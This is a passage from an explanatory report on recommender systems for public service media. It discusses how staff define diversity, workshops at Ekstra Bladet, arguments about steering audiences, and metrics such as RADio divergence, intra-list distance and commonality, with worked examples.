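| Deliberative | *Pensions*, *Rents*, *Voting* | Yes | A calmer article making the same case would be better |
| Critical | *Steps*, *Carers*, *Rents* | Less important than who gets heard | A reason to run it |

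*Rents* appears on all four pages. The participatory and deliberative pages have the same items in a different order, while the liberal and critical pages share only *Rents*.

The models also imply different quantities. Suppose the site's election coverage mentions parties 20 times in a day, and one of the seven parties has 5% support. If mentions should match support, as the participatory model suggests, that party should get one. Equal treatment, which suits the deliberative model, would give it about three. The critical model might justify more than three if the party speaks for people whom the others ignore, and the liberal model sets no target. Three mentions could therefore be too many, about right or too few, depending on the model, so any metric that expresses these models needs a target as well as a scale.

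The legal duties lean towards some models but don't settle which one a broadcaster should use. The German phrase about open opinion-forming and broad discourse sounds deliberative. The BBC Charter's aim that audiences take part in democracy "as active and informed citizens" is closer to the participatory model. But neither text prevents a broadcaster from using a deliberative ranking for the top of its news page and a liberal one for its comedies.

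### What staff at three Dutch organisations meant by diversity

Practitioners seldom talk in terms of democratic theory. Between December 2022 and March 2023, Vrijenhoek and colleagues interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public organisations that were building or considering recommenders: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. The interviewees included managers, curators, product owners and developers.

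Each interviewee also acted as a recommender. The researchers laid out 15 items from the organisation's catalogue or a similar one, with titles, summaries and pictures, and asked the interviewee to pick a diverse set of five. They deliberately kept the instructions vague and did not describe a user. They were interested in the reasoning, which interviewees had to speak aloud as they chose.

Nearly everyone tried to mix subjects or genres, but they had very different ideas of what else made a selection diverse. One person at the library wanted five books on a single theme, LGBTQ lives, from different cultures and periods. Others looked for variety inside each item, such as a political programme with guests from most of the major parties. Some thought about the user, and wanted either to help people recognise themselves in a programme or to show them something outside their usual interests.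 Others wanted the selection to reflect society as it is, or to make up for society's imbalances. For those who wanted to make up for imbalances, a very popular item added little because, as a broadcaster employee said, "It's going to be on the website probably anyway".

Interviewees sometimes wanted less variety. The news organisation would not sacrifice quality for variety. Library staff disagreed about whether the library should accept people reading only comics and manga or nudge them towards more literary books.

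Some of these ideas would also be difficult to build. A broadcaster needs to know the ethnicity of the viewer and of the people on screen to recommend programmes that represent the viewer's ethnic group, or that deliberately do not. Broadcasters usually lack this sensitive information and may not want to collect it.

The exercise does not show which meanings are most common. The researchers chose the 15 items, so interviewees were less likely to mention an aspect missing from them, and nine of the twelve interviewees were men and eleven were white. But just twelve people in one small country and one sector gave all these meanings, so a team is unlikely to share a definition of diversity without discussing it first.

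The three organisations also gave different people the final say. At the news organisation, editors chose the front page and could switch off the recommenders at any time. Staff there thought that diversity depended mainly on how journalists chose and wrote stories, and that a recommender's position and heading mattered more than its ranking. The broadcaster combined predicted interest with a score from a daily audience survey, and its staff insisted that users must always be in charge of what they watch.

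Earlier studies found similar disagreements. Mariella Bastian and colleagues interviewed staff from different departments of two newspapers for *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA* (2021). According to Vrijenhoek and colleagues, the interviewees saw diversity as a core value for a news recommender but differed on how important each value was. In Jannick Sørensen's 2019 interviews at nine European public broadcasters, staff thought diversity was essential but were reluctant to leave it to an algorithm.

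Agreeing on values is not enough if another department's targets take precedence. Karin van Es and Dennis Nguyen held separate workshops with newsroom and technical staff at the Dutch publisher DPG Media. Vrijenhoek reports from that study that the developers had nothing against journalistic values, but that pressure inside the company pushed them towards business logic.

### Four workshops at Ekstra Bladet

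Vrijenhoek's thesis describes an attempt to bring both groups together. Seven to ten editorial, technical, business and strategy staff at Ekstra Bladet attended each of four two-hour workshops. Several had never talked to colleagues from the other department before.

In the first session, on the newspaper's mission, participants said Ekstra Bladet aims to inform and entertain, challenge authority and "give a voice to the little guy". They hoped a recommender would connect readers with stories they had missed, but worried it would fill the page with soft news. One said "we don't mind being biased", provided the newsroom decides in which direction.

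In the second session, the participants wrote objectives. Each had to specify what a recommender does and why, where on the site it appears, and who uses it and when. This made them stop treating "the recommender" as one thing. A group of stories near the top of the front page should offer a good mix of the day's important subjects. Another recommender should show infrequent visitors the stories that had been prominent since their last visit. A third, below each article, should get as many further clicks as possible. The participants had no objection to ranking by engagement as long as it was confined to that spot.

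In the third session, participants turned the objectives into metrics. For each one, they had to say what they wanted to measure, in what context, and what value they hoped to see. Over the following months, the researchers built prototypes from the paper's published reading log and ran them on four ranking methods, one of them random.

| What participants wanted | How the researchers approximated it |
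|---|---|
| Each group of recommendations should feel like Ekstra Bladet | How closely its mix of categories matches that of the whole site |
| Surprise | How far the topics differ from those the reader has read before |
| Niche stories should find their readers | Share of articles in the bottom quarter for page views |
| Newsworthy stories at the top | Share of hard news, with higher places counting for more |
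| More of the paper's own valuable articles, fewer from news agencies | Share of articles behind the paywall |
| No stories that events have overtaken | Average age of the articles |
| The "page 9 girl", a daily lingerie photo, only for people who want it | Whether the reader has opened such an item before |

Several of these metrics are crude. For instance, the log did not record which articles came from an agency, so the researchers used the paywall as a proxy. They also kept the niche metric simple to give people something to criticise.

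In the fourth session, participants rejected the newsworthiness metric, although they had suggested dividing hard news from soft themselves. They asked whether weather and crime counted as hard news, and now thought that newsworthiness depended on the moment. Drones, for example, had been a niche subject until people spotted Russian ones over Copenhagen and every drone story became breaking news. One participant also objected to treating low page views as a sign of niche appeal: "maybe the article wasn't clicked a lot because it was just bad."

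An editor could keep a daily list of important and niche topics, but the participants were sure that nobody at Ekstra Bladet would do it. They suggested using AI instead. Vrijenhoek points out that an AI classifier would make the metrics harder to understand, and the participants also wanted to understand them fully. The participants mostly read the charts correctly but weren't confident that they had, and one asked what an editor was supposed to do about a poor score.

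The workshops produced clearer objectives, seven rough metrics and a list of further work, but no new recommender. They involved one tabloid and no readers. Participants talked among themselves in Danish, which the moderator did not speak, so some of their reasoning is probably lost. For another organisation, the sequence is likely to be more useful than the metrics, especially building something quickly and letting editors find fault with it. Vrijenhoek also recommends appointing one person who understands the whole system and can liaise between the teams.

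The participants also declined responsibility for political balance. Einarsson and colleagues had earlier followed Ekstra Bladet's readers during the 2022 Danish election. Readers with personalised recommendations consumed more soft news and, to a lesser extent, saw more coverage of right-wing parties than those who saw only the editors' front page. The effect was small, and the researchers could not firmly attribute it to the recommender. When political balance came up in the workshops, one participant said that giving each party equal time was a job for public service media. Vrijenhoek concludes that a recommender can faithfully reflect a newsroom's choices without necessarily benefiting society.

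### May an organisation steer its audience?

Defenders of ranking by mission often begin with the fact that every ranking carries values. In short:

1. A catalogue has more items than a page has places, so any way of filling the page favours some items over others.
2. No ranking can therefore be neutral.
3. Since no ranking is neutral, ranking by the organisation's mission is permissible.

The first two steps are sound. Even random selection favours whatever an organisation makes most of, such as Ekstra Bladet's auto-generated articles.

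The third step does not follow from the others. If neutrality is impossible, nobody can fault a mission-based ranking merely for not being neutral. But the same reasoning would excuse a ranking that favoured the owner's political party. The argument also needs the premise that the organisation has a mandate to choose for its audience and that the ranking stays within that mandate.

Public broadcasters get their mandate from a charter or a law. They need a strong one, because in countries such as Germany and the UK many people must pay for them whether or not they approve of the recommendations. A newspaper relies on its freedom to publish what it likes and on its readers' freedom to cancel, so it can be more opinionated. In both cases, the mandate usually sets out purposes but not details. The German media treaty, for example, doesn't specify whether politics should get two or four of every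 ten recommendations. Such choices need a separate justification and someone accountable for them.

A subtler objection is that some rankings steer readers less than others. A list with the newest items first favours whoever publishes most often, but readers can see how it works, and no editor has weighted it towards a view of what is good for them. Such differences matter even though no ranking is perfectly neutral.

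Defenders can reply that the meaning of "less" is unclear here. On a busy news site, a newest-first list pushes the morning's most important report far down the page by lunchtime, and readers who miss it might not feel that the site had left them alone. That is a good reply to anyone who wants chronological order everywhere, but the objection still gives a team reason to prefer the mildest method that achieves its goal. If pinning one election guide to the top of the page is enough, the team needn't also reduce the football in Maja's recommendations.

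Another concern is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. A broadcaster that pushes a documentary on a viewer who wants a quiz after a hard day seems to think it knows better, and may drive the viewer to Netflix. The Ekstra Bladet participants also worried about recommending content that makes people leave.

The usual reply to the charge of paternalism is that users can ignore a recommendation. A quiz ranked below a documentary is still in the catalogue, and the service can offer a search box, an explanation of why the documentary appeared and a switch to turn personalisation off. These options help a good deal, but less if hardly anyone uses them, because most people then get the default. Some of the steering is also not strictly paternalistic. Recommending an election guide, for example, is partly for the benefit of everyone else who has to live with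 the result. That changes the justification, though it may not reassure a reader who dislikes being steered.

The most serious objection for public broadcasters may be political pressure. Once a recommender has an adjustable weight for a value such as balance, politicians can demand changes to it. In Belgium, the government's 2023 to 2027 contract with the French-language broadcaster RTBF already calls for it to develop a public-service algorithm that prevents emotional polarisation. Most people would support that aim, but a minister under pressure might call any tough interview polarising.

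A broadcaster is better protected from political pressure if legislators define the purposes, it sets the weights, and an independent body reviews the outcome. Leaving the ranking to clicks would not protect it fully, because politicians can complain about those results too. The German system comes close to separating the roles this way. State leaders appoint only two of the Medienrat's six members, and BLM's text of the treaty makes all six free from instructions. It also helps to publish a list of goals and changes, like the one the BBC must produce for its online duties. Such a list shows lobbyists what to target, but it makes it harder to hide a change made after a minister's phone call.

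With these additions, the argument supports only the view that an organisation with a mandate may rank by its mission if it is open about doing so, gives people an easy way to bypass the ranking, and answers to someone other than the government of the day. Whether its audience ends up better off is a separate, empirical question.

### Does personalisation undermine universality?

Some critics object to personalisation itself, whatever values guide it. If public service media exist partly to give a society something in common, personalisation works against that purpose, because it leaves people with fewer reports that they have all seen and can discuss. It also makes a broadcaster's impartiality harder for outsiders to judge, since only the broadcaster can see what it recommends to every user.

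Defenders of personalisation answer that a single page for everybody best suited people whose tastes, language and reading ability were close to what the editors imagined, and that others went elsewhere. At the Dutch broadcaster, one interviewee said that diversity meant not recommending the same things to everyone. Another wanted each viewer to feel that the catalogue held something for them. On this view, personalisation serves universality because it lets a broadcaster reach people poorly served by the standard page.

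The German reform requires broadcasters to develop their services around the needs of particular users. The official explanation in Bremische Bürgerschaft's document also includes the aim of a shared, fact-based level of discussion for people in town and country, old and young.

The conflict depends partly on how much of the page is personalised. If each user saw five items drawn independently at random from a pool of 50, two users would have on average 0.5 items in common (5 × 5 ÷ 50). If editors fix two of the five places for everyone and leave the other three to chance, the average rises to about 2.2 (2 + 3 × 3 ÷ 48). Real lists usually overlap more than random ones, since recommenders tend to favour popular items. The critics' case is therefore weak against a personalised row halfway down an edited page, but much stronger against a page with no fixed places.

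What the recommender varies also matters. The Dutch news organisation was interested in giving everyone the same story in different forms, as text, video or audio, or in simpler language. That would keep the subject in common and might reach people who struggle with the standard version. It wouldn't work for drama, where there is no story that everyone needs to know, but the case for a common selection is weaker there anyway.

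Neither side can promise a shared experience. On-demand viewers watch at different times, and two people shown the same page may choose different programmes. A broadcaster that dropped personalisation would not regain the single audience Reith had in mind, but it would at least know that everyone had been offered the same news.

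## Measuring recommendation lists against the mission

A team can check whether the latest bulletin is in the top two rows on 99% of visits simply by counting. Checking whether a recommender offers enough variety, or leaves its audience with something in common, is harder because the team must first decide which differences between programmes matter.

Researchers measure the diversity of recommendation lists in two ways. Descriptive diversity is variety of any kind, and its measures work as well for retail products as for news. Normative diversity is judged by what a stated view of democracy or of the mission requires. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) describes it as aligning recommenders with ethical and democratic responsibilities. The descriptive measures are simpler, and at least one large broadcaster has based its public-value reporting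 on them.

### ZDF's four measures

By 2023, automatic recommendations accounted for half of the viewing from the start page of the German broadcaster ZDF's streaming service. ZDF staff argue in *Translating the Public Service Media Remit into Metrics and Algorithms* (2022) that values are not easy to measure directly, so the broadcaster has to translate them into "public value metrics". Grün sets out ZDF's four metrics as questions in *Personalization@ZDF* (2023). The formulas in the table are common in the field, and ZDF's own may differ in detail.

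| Measure | ZDF's question | A common formula |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "how much of the catalog?" | Items recommended to at least one user ÷ items in the catalogue |
| Novelty | "how often niche content?" | Average over the list of −log₂(share of users who have played the item) |
| Diversity | "how diverse is the content?" | Average distance between pairs of items in the list |
| Serendipity | "how often is content outside prior known areas of interest?" | Items that are both unexpected and liked ÷ items in the list |

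Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the recommender shows to at least one person, so it also reveals how much stays hidden. If a site has 250 articles and recommends the same five to everyone, its coverage is 2%. But an article counts as covered even if only one person sees it once, at the bottom of a list. A recommender could give 99% of its recommendations to ten popular articles and still cover the whole catalogue. Coverage also rises with the number of users and the length of the period, so figures are comparable only when they come from audiences of similar size and periods of similar length.

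Popularity share, the share of recommendations that go to the most popular items, fills part of this gap. A team might define "most popular" as the top 1% of programmes by plays last month, and divide the number of recommendation places those programmes received by the total number of places. The recommender with ten hits would then have full coverage but a popularity share of 99%, assuming the hits are in that top 1%. Grün reports that ZDF recently added popularity to its published metrics. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) reports ARD's own tests of popularity bias, coverage and diversity. A low popularity share isn't always good, though, because most people probably should see the results programme on election night.

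A high novelty score means that few people have played the recommended items. A programme that half of all users have played scores 1, and one that only one user in 1,024 has played scores 10. The score can't distinguish a good programme that has been overlooked from one that people tried and warned others against. Vrijenhoek uses "novelty" differently, for how much an item differs from what the user has seen before. In that sense, a hit drama may be new to a football fan, and a niche podcast is familiar to its subscribers. When a supplier promises novelty, buyers should ask which meaning it intends.

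A recommendation is serendipitous if it is unexpected and the user is glad to have found it. ZDF's question covers only unexpectedness, so a random selection would score very well. Measuring whether the user was glad requires some sign that they were pleased, and a click is a weak one. The measure also assumes that the service knows the user's interests. If someone watches documentaries on a partner's profile, opening one on their own will look like a surprising discovery.

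ZDF does not combine the measures into one score. Grün says each measure's importance varies with the use case, which makes sense, since a row called "Newly available" and a row that suggests the next video have different purposes.

### Why intra-list distance is not enough

ZDF's diversity question is the hardest of the four to turn into a number. The usual answer is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between pairs of items in one recommendation list. For a list of *n* items it is:

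ILD = 2 ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)) × the sum of *d*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of items *i* and *j*

The developer has to define *d*, the distance between two items. Suppose it is 0 for two items in the same category and 1 otherwise, and a row contains, in order, entertainment, entertainment, news, entertainment and culture. Three of the ten pairs consist of two entertainment items and have a distance of 0. The other seven have a distance of 1, so the intra-list distance is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

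A list with three news items, one entertainment item and one cultural item also scores 0.7, as does E, E, N, E, C in any other order. A broadcaster therefore can't use this score to check whether entertainment is crowding out news.

The formula leaves two questions open. One is which differences matter. Three articles that assess the same housing plan from the left, the centre and the right are very similar in subject and may share most of their vocabulary, while a transfer rumour, a recipe and a horoscope differ widely in both. But if the mission is to help people weigh arguments before an election, the housing articles are the more diverse selection.

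Developers often calculate intra-list distance by comparing the words in articles. Vrijenhoek did this for four neural recommenders trained on Microsoft's news dataset, MIND, and all four scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Two news articles seldom share many distinctive words, so almost any list looks diverse. Informfully's *Diversity Metrics*, a guide to software for news recommenders, calculates the distance separately for four features, including category and title, instead of giving a single score. A team can then see which features vary within a list, though it still has to decide which ones matter.

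The other open question is how much difference is enough. The formula has a maximum but no target, so people tend to treat a higher score as better. Five items from five categories would score 1.0, even if a viewer had asked for a comedy evening. *D-RDW* (2025), which tests a method for diversifying lists on Ekstra Bladet's reading log, first chooses a target mix of articles. It then calculates the intra-list distance that mix would give and uses that as the target instead of the usual maximum of 1.

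### RADio: comparing a list with a reference

RADio, which Vrijenhoek developed with four co-authors, measures diversity as the divergence between the distribution of a list's contents and a target distribution that the team chooses. A score of 0 means the two are identical, and 1 means they have nothing in common. The method has four steps.

1. **Choose a feature.** This might be subject, difficulty, emotional tone or the political parties mentioned. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses media frames, meaning the angle from which an article presents an issue, such as its cost or its fairness.
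2. **Choose a reference distribution.** The options include everything available that day, what the user has read before, what another user received, or an ideal mix that editors have written down.
3. **Weight the list by rank.** People are more likely to see the top of a list, so each item gets a weight of 1 ÷ its rank. The share of a category is the sum of its items' weights divided by the sum of all the weights.
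4. **Compute the divergence.** RADio uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with the midpoint between them.

If *P* is the reference share of a category, *Q* is its share of the list and *M* is (*P* + *Q*) ÷ 2, then:

JS = the sum over all categories of ½*P* log₂(*P* ÷ *M*) + ½*Q* log₂(*Q* ÷ *M*)

This example uses the row E, E, N, E, C again. The feature is category, and the reference is the pool of available programmes, which is 50% entertainment, 30% news and 20% culture. Without weighting, the row is 60% entertainment, 20% news and 20% culture.

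| | Pool (*P*) | List (*Q*) | Midpoint (*M*) | Contribution to JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Culture | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.011 |

News, for example, contributes ½ × 0.3 × log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.25) + ½ × 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.25) = 0.039 − 0.032 = 0.007.

With weighting, the five places count for 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 2.283. Entertainment has the first, second and fourth places, so its share is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 2.283, or about 77%. News has 0.333 ÷ 2.283, about 15%, and culture has 0.2 ÷ 2.283, about 9%.

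| | Pool (*P*) | Weighted list (*Q*) | Midpoint (*M*) | Contribution to JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.50 | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.020 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.146 | 0.223 | 0.020 |
| Culture | 0.20 | 0.088 | 0.144 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.056 |

The divergence is five times as large because the first two programmes in the row are entertainment and culture comes last. RADio reports the square roots of these numbers, about 0.10 and 0.24, because the square root behaves like an ordinary distance.

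RADio can also weight positions by the gentler discount from NDCG, the accuracy score for ranked lists, which would give a divergence of 0.030. Steep weights suit a long page that few people scroll down, but they probably exaggerate the advantage of first place when all five programmes are visible at once on a television. *Democratizing News Recommenders* turns the weighting off because it studies the pool of candidates and not their order.

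Earlier work on calibration, which compares a list with a user's past choices, used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This measure is infinite if the reference contains a category that the list lacks, unless the developer adds a small correction. Short lists often lack a category, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite, is easier to use.

Short lists also can't always match the reference exactly. Five places can't contain 50% entertainment, so even the best unweighted row won't score 0. If an editor replaces one entertainment programme with news, the row becomes 40% entertainment, 40% news and 20% culture, and the score is 0.009. The row now has too much news instead of too little, but the score has hardly changed. Divergence measures how far a list is from the reference but not in which direction, so a team should always look at the shares as well.

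### The five metrics

RADio grew out of *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), which proposed five metrics for news recommenders. These had different scales and mostly ignored the order of the list. RADio expresses all five as divergences. The table gives the score that Vrijenhoek assigns to each of Helberger's four models of democracy. "Low" means close to the reference, and a dash means the model sets no target.

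| Metric | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Subjects in the list and in the user's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Difficulty of the list and of the user's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in two users' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Emotional strength of the list and of the available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
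| Representation | Viewpoints in the list and in a chosen reference | – | In proportion to the pool | Equal shares | Inverse of the pool |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices in the list and in the available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

Calibration measures how closely a recommender follows a user's habits. The liberal model favours a close match in both subject and difficulty. The participatory model favours a close match only in difficulty, so that a reader who usually skips economics still gets news about the budget, in a version they can follow. In an earlier table in the thesis, "high" calibration means a close match, whereas a high divergence score means a poor one, so comparing studies requires knowing which scale each one uses.

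Fragmentation is the metric most relevant to the concern about universality. Software first groups articles about the same event, so two reports of one flood count as the same story. It then compares the recommendation lists of pairs of users. A service with a million users has about 500 billion pairs, so the team takes a random sample.

The activation metric relies on sentiment software that rates a text from very negative to very positive. It uses only the strength of the rating, so a furious column and an ecstatic one both count as strongly emotional. It is based on the assumption that emotional writing stirs readers and that this leads them to act, although anger can also make people turn away.

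Measuring representation requires software that recognises viewpoints, which is difficult even for people. Tests use mentions of politicians and parties as a proxy for viewpoints, so an article that attacks a party's tax plan counts the same as one that defends it.

The alternative voices metric concerns who speaks or appears, whatever their opinion. The test on Microsoft's data used an especially crude proxy for minority status, counting a person as a minority voice if the software couldn't link them to a Wikipedia page. That rule classes a famous campaigner for disabled people as a majority voice and any obscure local businessman as a minority voice.

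Converting everything to a divergence made the metrics comparable, but two of them no longer show whether a list has more or less of what they measure than the available articles do. Suppose 10% of the people mentioned in the available articles belong to a minority. A list in which 30% do has an unweighted divergence of 0.047, while a list that leaves them out has one of 0.052. A team that followed the critical model and aimed for a high score would prefer the list without them. The original formula was a ratio and would have given 3.9 for the first list and 0 for the second. Activation has the same weakness, since a very calm list drawn from angry coverage also diverges strongly. The safer approach, already used for representation, is to write down the desired mix, make it the reference, and aim for a low score.

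### What RADio found on Microsoft's data

Vrijenhoek and her co-authors applied the metrics to the top ten recommendations of several methods on MIND. The table shows four of these methods, including the neural recommenders LSTUR and NRMS. The scores are square roots.

| | LSTUR | NRMS | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Fragmentation | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
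| Activation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The neural recommenders followed people's reading habits more closely than the simple methods did, but the two groups were otherwise hard to distinguish.

Two results look odd. The most-popular lists had a fragmentation score of 0.89, although the score would be 0 if everyone received the same articles. Much of the fragmentation probably came from MSN's earlier selection, because each method could only reorder the articles MSN had already shown each visitor. Random lists also diverged most from the pool, although thousands of them together would mirror it. Chance makes any short list differ from the pool, but this should affect the neural recommenders as well. The gap may partly reflect how the test handled its random lists, which it drew at a later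 stage than the others. It would be unwise to conclude that random selection serves the critical model best, and Vrijenhoek also rejects that conclusion.

The same analysis shows that scores depend heavily on small measurement choices. When the researchers calculated calibration with subcategories, such as American football in place of sport, the average divergence rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 with no change to the recommendations. The divergence fell when they judged each user's lists together over several days, because small categories had more chances to appear. A broadcaster that owes its audience breadth over a week should therefore measure a week of lists together. An average can also hide a group of users whose lists are always far from the target, so it helps to plot each user's score.

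### Commonality: measuring shared exposure

Most measures average over users, so very good lists for some users can make up for poor lists for others. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) argue that averaging suits personalisation but not universality. Starting from the principles of public service media, they propose a measure of how far a recommender makes a whole population familiar with kinds of culture that editors have chosen, such as films by women or music from West Africa.

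The calculation starts with one user. It assumes that people read down a list and may stop after any item. The chance of stopping at position *k* is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where γ is the chance of continuing at each step. A user's familiarity with category *g* is the share of that category they can expect to have seen by the time they stop:

*F*(user, *g*) = the sum over all positions *k* of (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ × (items from *g* in the top *k* ÷ all items in *g*)

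Suppose editors want to promote two Welsh films, which are first and third in Sara's list, and γ is 0.5. Half the time she stops at the first item and has seen one of the two films. A quarter of the time she stops at the second item and has still seen only one. The remaining quarter of the time she sees both. Her familiarity is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

Commonality multiplies this number across all users:

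*C*(*g*) = *F*(user 1, *g*) × *F*(user 2, *g*) × … × *F*(user *m*, *g*)

If two users each have a familiarity of 0.3, commonality is the product, 0.09. If they have 0.5 and 0.1, the average is the same but commonality is only 0.05, and if either has 0, commonality is 0. With thousands of users the product becomes tiny, so the researchers use its logarithm. To combine several categories, they rank the competing recommenders within each one and add up the ranks. The result shows which recommender did best, but not by how much or whether any was good enough.

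Commonality, unlike fragmentation, measures a shared kind of experience. A site that recommends the same celebrity story to everyone has low fragmentation, but its commonality is 0 if editors chose Welsh film as the category to promote. Two people can both raise commonality by seeing different Welsh films, though they may not have a programme in common to discuss.

Ferraro and colleagues tested the measure on public data about films, music and books, with 6,000 to 19,000 users in each. They chose the categories themselves, including women and non-binary creators, independent production and non-Western regions. They ranked the same recommenders by commonality and by other measures, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that again runs from −1 to 1.

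| Compared with commonality | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NDCG) | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Rank-weighted intra-list distance, by genre | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Choosing the most accurate recommender is therefore an unreliable way to get shared exposure. The researchers also conclude that commonality captures something existing measures lack. This is true mathematically, but the table makes it less clear that the difference matters in practice. A tau of 0.73 means that the two measures rank about 86% of pairs of recommenders in the same order, and 0.85 means about 93%. On these data, a team already using this kind of intra-list distance would usually have preferred the same recommenders. Commonality might add more on a service where a few users get much worse lists than the rest.

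The measure held up fairly well when the researchers deleted category labels at random, and most of the fairness and diversity measures they compared it with did worse. Real gaps are unlikely to be random, however, because a small producer's film is more likely to lack a label than a studio's. The formula also assumes that all users start with the same knowledge, and the researchers did not ask anyone whether they had become more familiar with anything.

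### The reference is a value judgement

RADio has an advantage over intra-list distance because it requires a team to state its reference, but it cannot show whether the reference is a good one. In the five-place example, the reference was the broadcaster's pool. If the broadcaster's remit gives entertainment, news and culture equal importance, the reference should be a third each, and the unweighted divergence of the same row rises from 0.011 to 0.052.

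The pool of candidates can also be skewed. The test on Microsoft's data compared the recommendations with the candidates that the software had to rank, and lifestyle's share of those was nearly four times its share of the catalogue. A recommender that matched the candidates perfectly would have scored 0 while reproducing that excess. Recommendations are therefore worth comparing with both the candidates and the full catalogue.

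Neither comparison would show that the newsroom neglects a region or a party. In such cases, Vrijenhoek suggests using an outside reference, such as competitors' coverage or the distribution of parties in government. These references also reflect values. A reference taken from the last election favours established parties over new ones, and a broadcaster that copies its competitors' mix loses some of the distinctiveness its charter may require.

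### Labels, and what people notice

All these measures depend on metadata. If someone mislabels one of the entertainment programmes in the example as culture, the unweighted divergence rises from 0.011 to 0.036. Writing about ZDF under the heading "No Diversity without Diverse Content", Grün says a broadcaster needs both varied programmes and metadata that make the variety usable.

Errors matter more for the features closest to democratic purposes. In Vrijenhoek's results, calibration by topic, which uses the publisher's own categories, showed clear patterns. The metrics that relied on software to detect parties or minority voices did not, and the researchers had no correct labels to check that software against. The divergence formula also treats categories as unrelated, so replacing a moderate left-wing party with a radical left-wing one counts the same as replacing it with a radical right-wing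 one if the shares are equal.

Even with perfect labels, a computed score may not match what people consider diverse. One of the Dutch interviewees wanted five LGBTQ books as a diverse set, but their intra-list distance by subject would be near 0. Similarly, a system with one label per programme would miss the variety within a debate between several parties. The interviews covered only staff, so they do not show how audiences perceive a list. Vrijenhoek recommends human evaluation involving editors. A simple version would be to show editors and viewers pairs of real lists, ask which is more diverse and why, and check how often the chosen measure matches their answers.

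### What public datasets lack

Most methods that a broadcaster can download or buy were tested on a few public datasets, so the evidence about their normative diversity depends on what those datasets contain. The survey by van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) covers the four datasets that researchers use most for news.

| Dataset | Source | Period | Papers using it, 2022–2024 | Share of articles that are news |
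|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | MSN News, an aggregator | October–November 2019 | 98 | 30% |
| Adressa | Adresseavisen, a Norwegian local paper | January–March 2017 | 31 | About 60% |
| EB-NeRD | Ekstra Bladet, a Danish tabloid | April–June 2023 | 9 | 22% |
| Globo | G1, a Brazilian news portal | October 2017 | 6 | Not stated (categories are number codes) |

None of the four datasets has labels for the viewpoints in an article, so calculating representation requires first building software to detect them. That software needs the full text, which only EB-NeRD includes. MIND and Adressa supplied web links instead, and these no longer worked by May 2025. EB-NeRD also has estimated sentiment scores and article types, which make it the most useful of the four for measuring activation.

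None of the periods includes a significant election, which is a serious problem for anyone interested in democracy. Ekstra Bladet chose its weeks to avoid elections and holidays because they might have caused unusual behaviour. That makes sense for a contest in predicting clicks, but a public broadcaster most needs to know what its recommender does during an election.

The datasets also contain little about readers. Even EB-NeRD gives gender for only 7% of users and age for 3%, so a developer can hardly check whether a method serves minorities or poorer areas as well as it serves everyone else. Only a fifth of the visits in MIND come from people with five or more visits, so there is little data for studying whether a person's reading broadens over time.

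A better dataset would focus on public affairs, include labels for viewpoint, style and format, and cover returning users over a longer period, with some information about who they are. van Drunen and Vrijenhoek point out that collecting this information about users conflicts with privacy, especially for marginalised groups. They also doubt that one dataset could be enough, because the relevant parties and minorities differ between countries and change over time. A method that balances Democrats and Republicans may not work for a Dutch or Danish debate with seven parties.

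An organisation with its own logs, full texts and editors is better placed than most researchers to measure its recommendations. It can label its output from a few weeks that include an election campaign, and calculate the measures on the lists its users received.

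## Scoring each programme or article for public value

Some goals depend on the worth of individual items, which measures of a whole list don't capture. For example, a newspaper that promises to show regular readers every essential story first has to know which stories are essential. A public value score is a number for an item's worth to the mission. It can come from editors, audience members or software.

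| Who scores | Procedure | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | Rate each story before publication | A little staff time for every item | Generous ratings, or the same rating for nearly everything |
| Audience | Answer survey questions about programmes or articles | Recruiting a panel and waiting for its answers | The wrong mix of people answering |
| Software | Applies written criteria or learned patterns to each text | Setting up and checking; each further item is cheap | The same mistake repeated across thousands of items |

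### Swedish Radio's editors

Reporters at Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, file news as audio clips, typically one to two minutes long. Before publication, an editor on the desk that produced the clip rates it on three criteria. Zachrison (2020), who then led the broadcaster's digital news development, described the criteria in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*.

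| Criterion | What the editor decides |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Whether the story is extraordinary, large, standard or light |
| Public service values | Whether it covers a neglected place or community, includes people affected, comes from the scene, conveys strong emotion, tells its story well in sound, or arose from dialogue with listeners |
| Life span | Short (such as traffic news), standard, or long (such as an investigation) |

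Software turns the ratings into a score, which determines the clip's position in playlists and on web pages. The score starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. In Zachrison's example, an important story starts with 25 points, enough for the top place on a normal day, but loses that place to a new standard story a couple of hours later.

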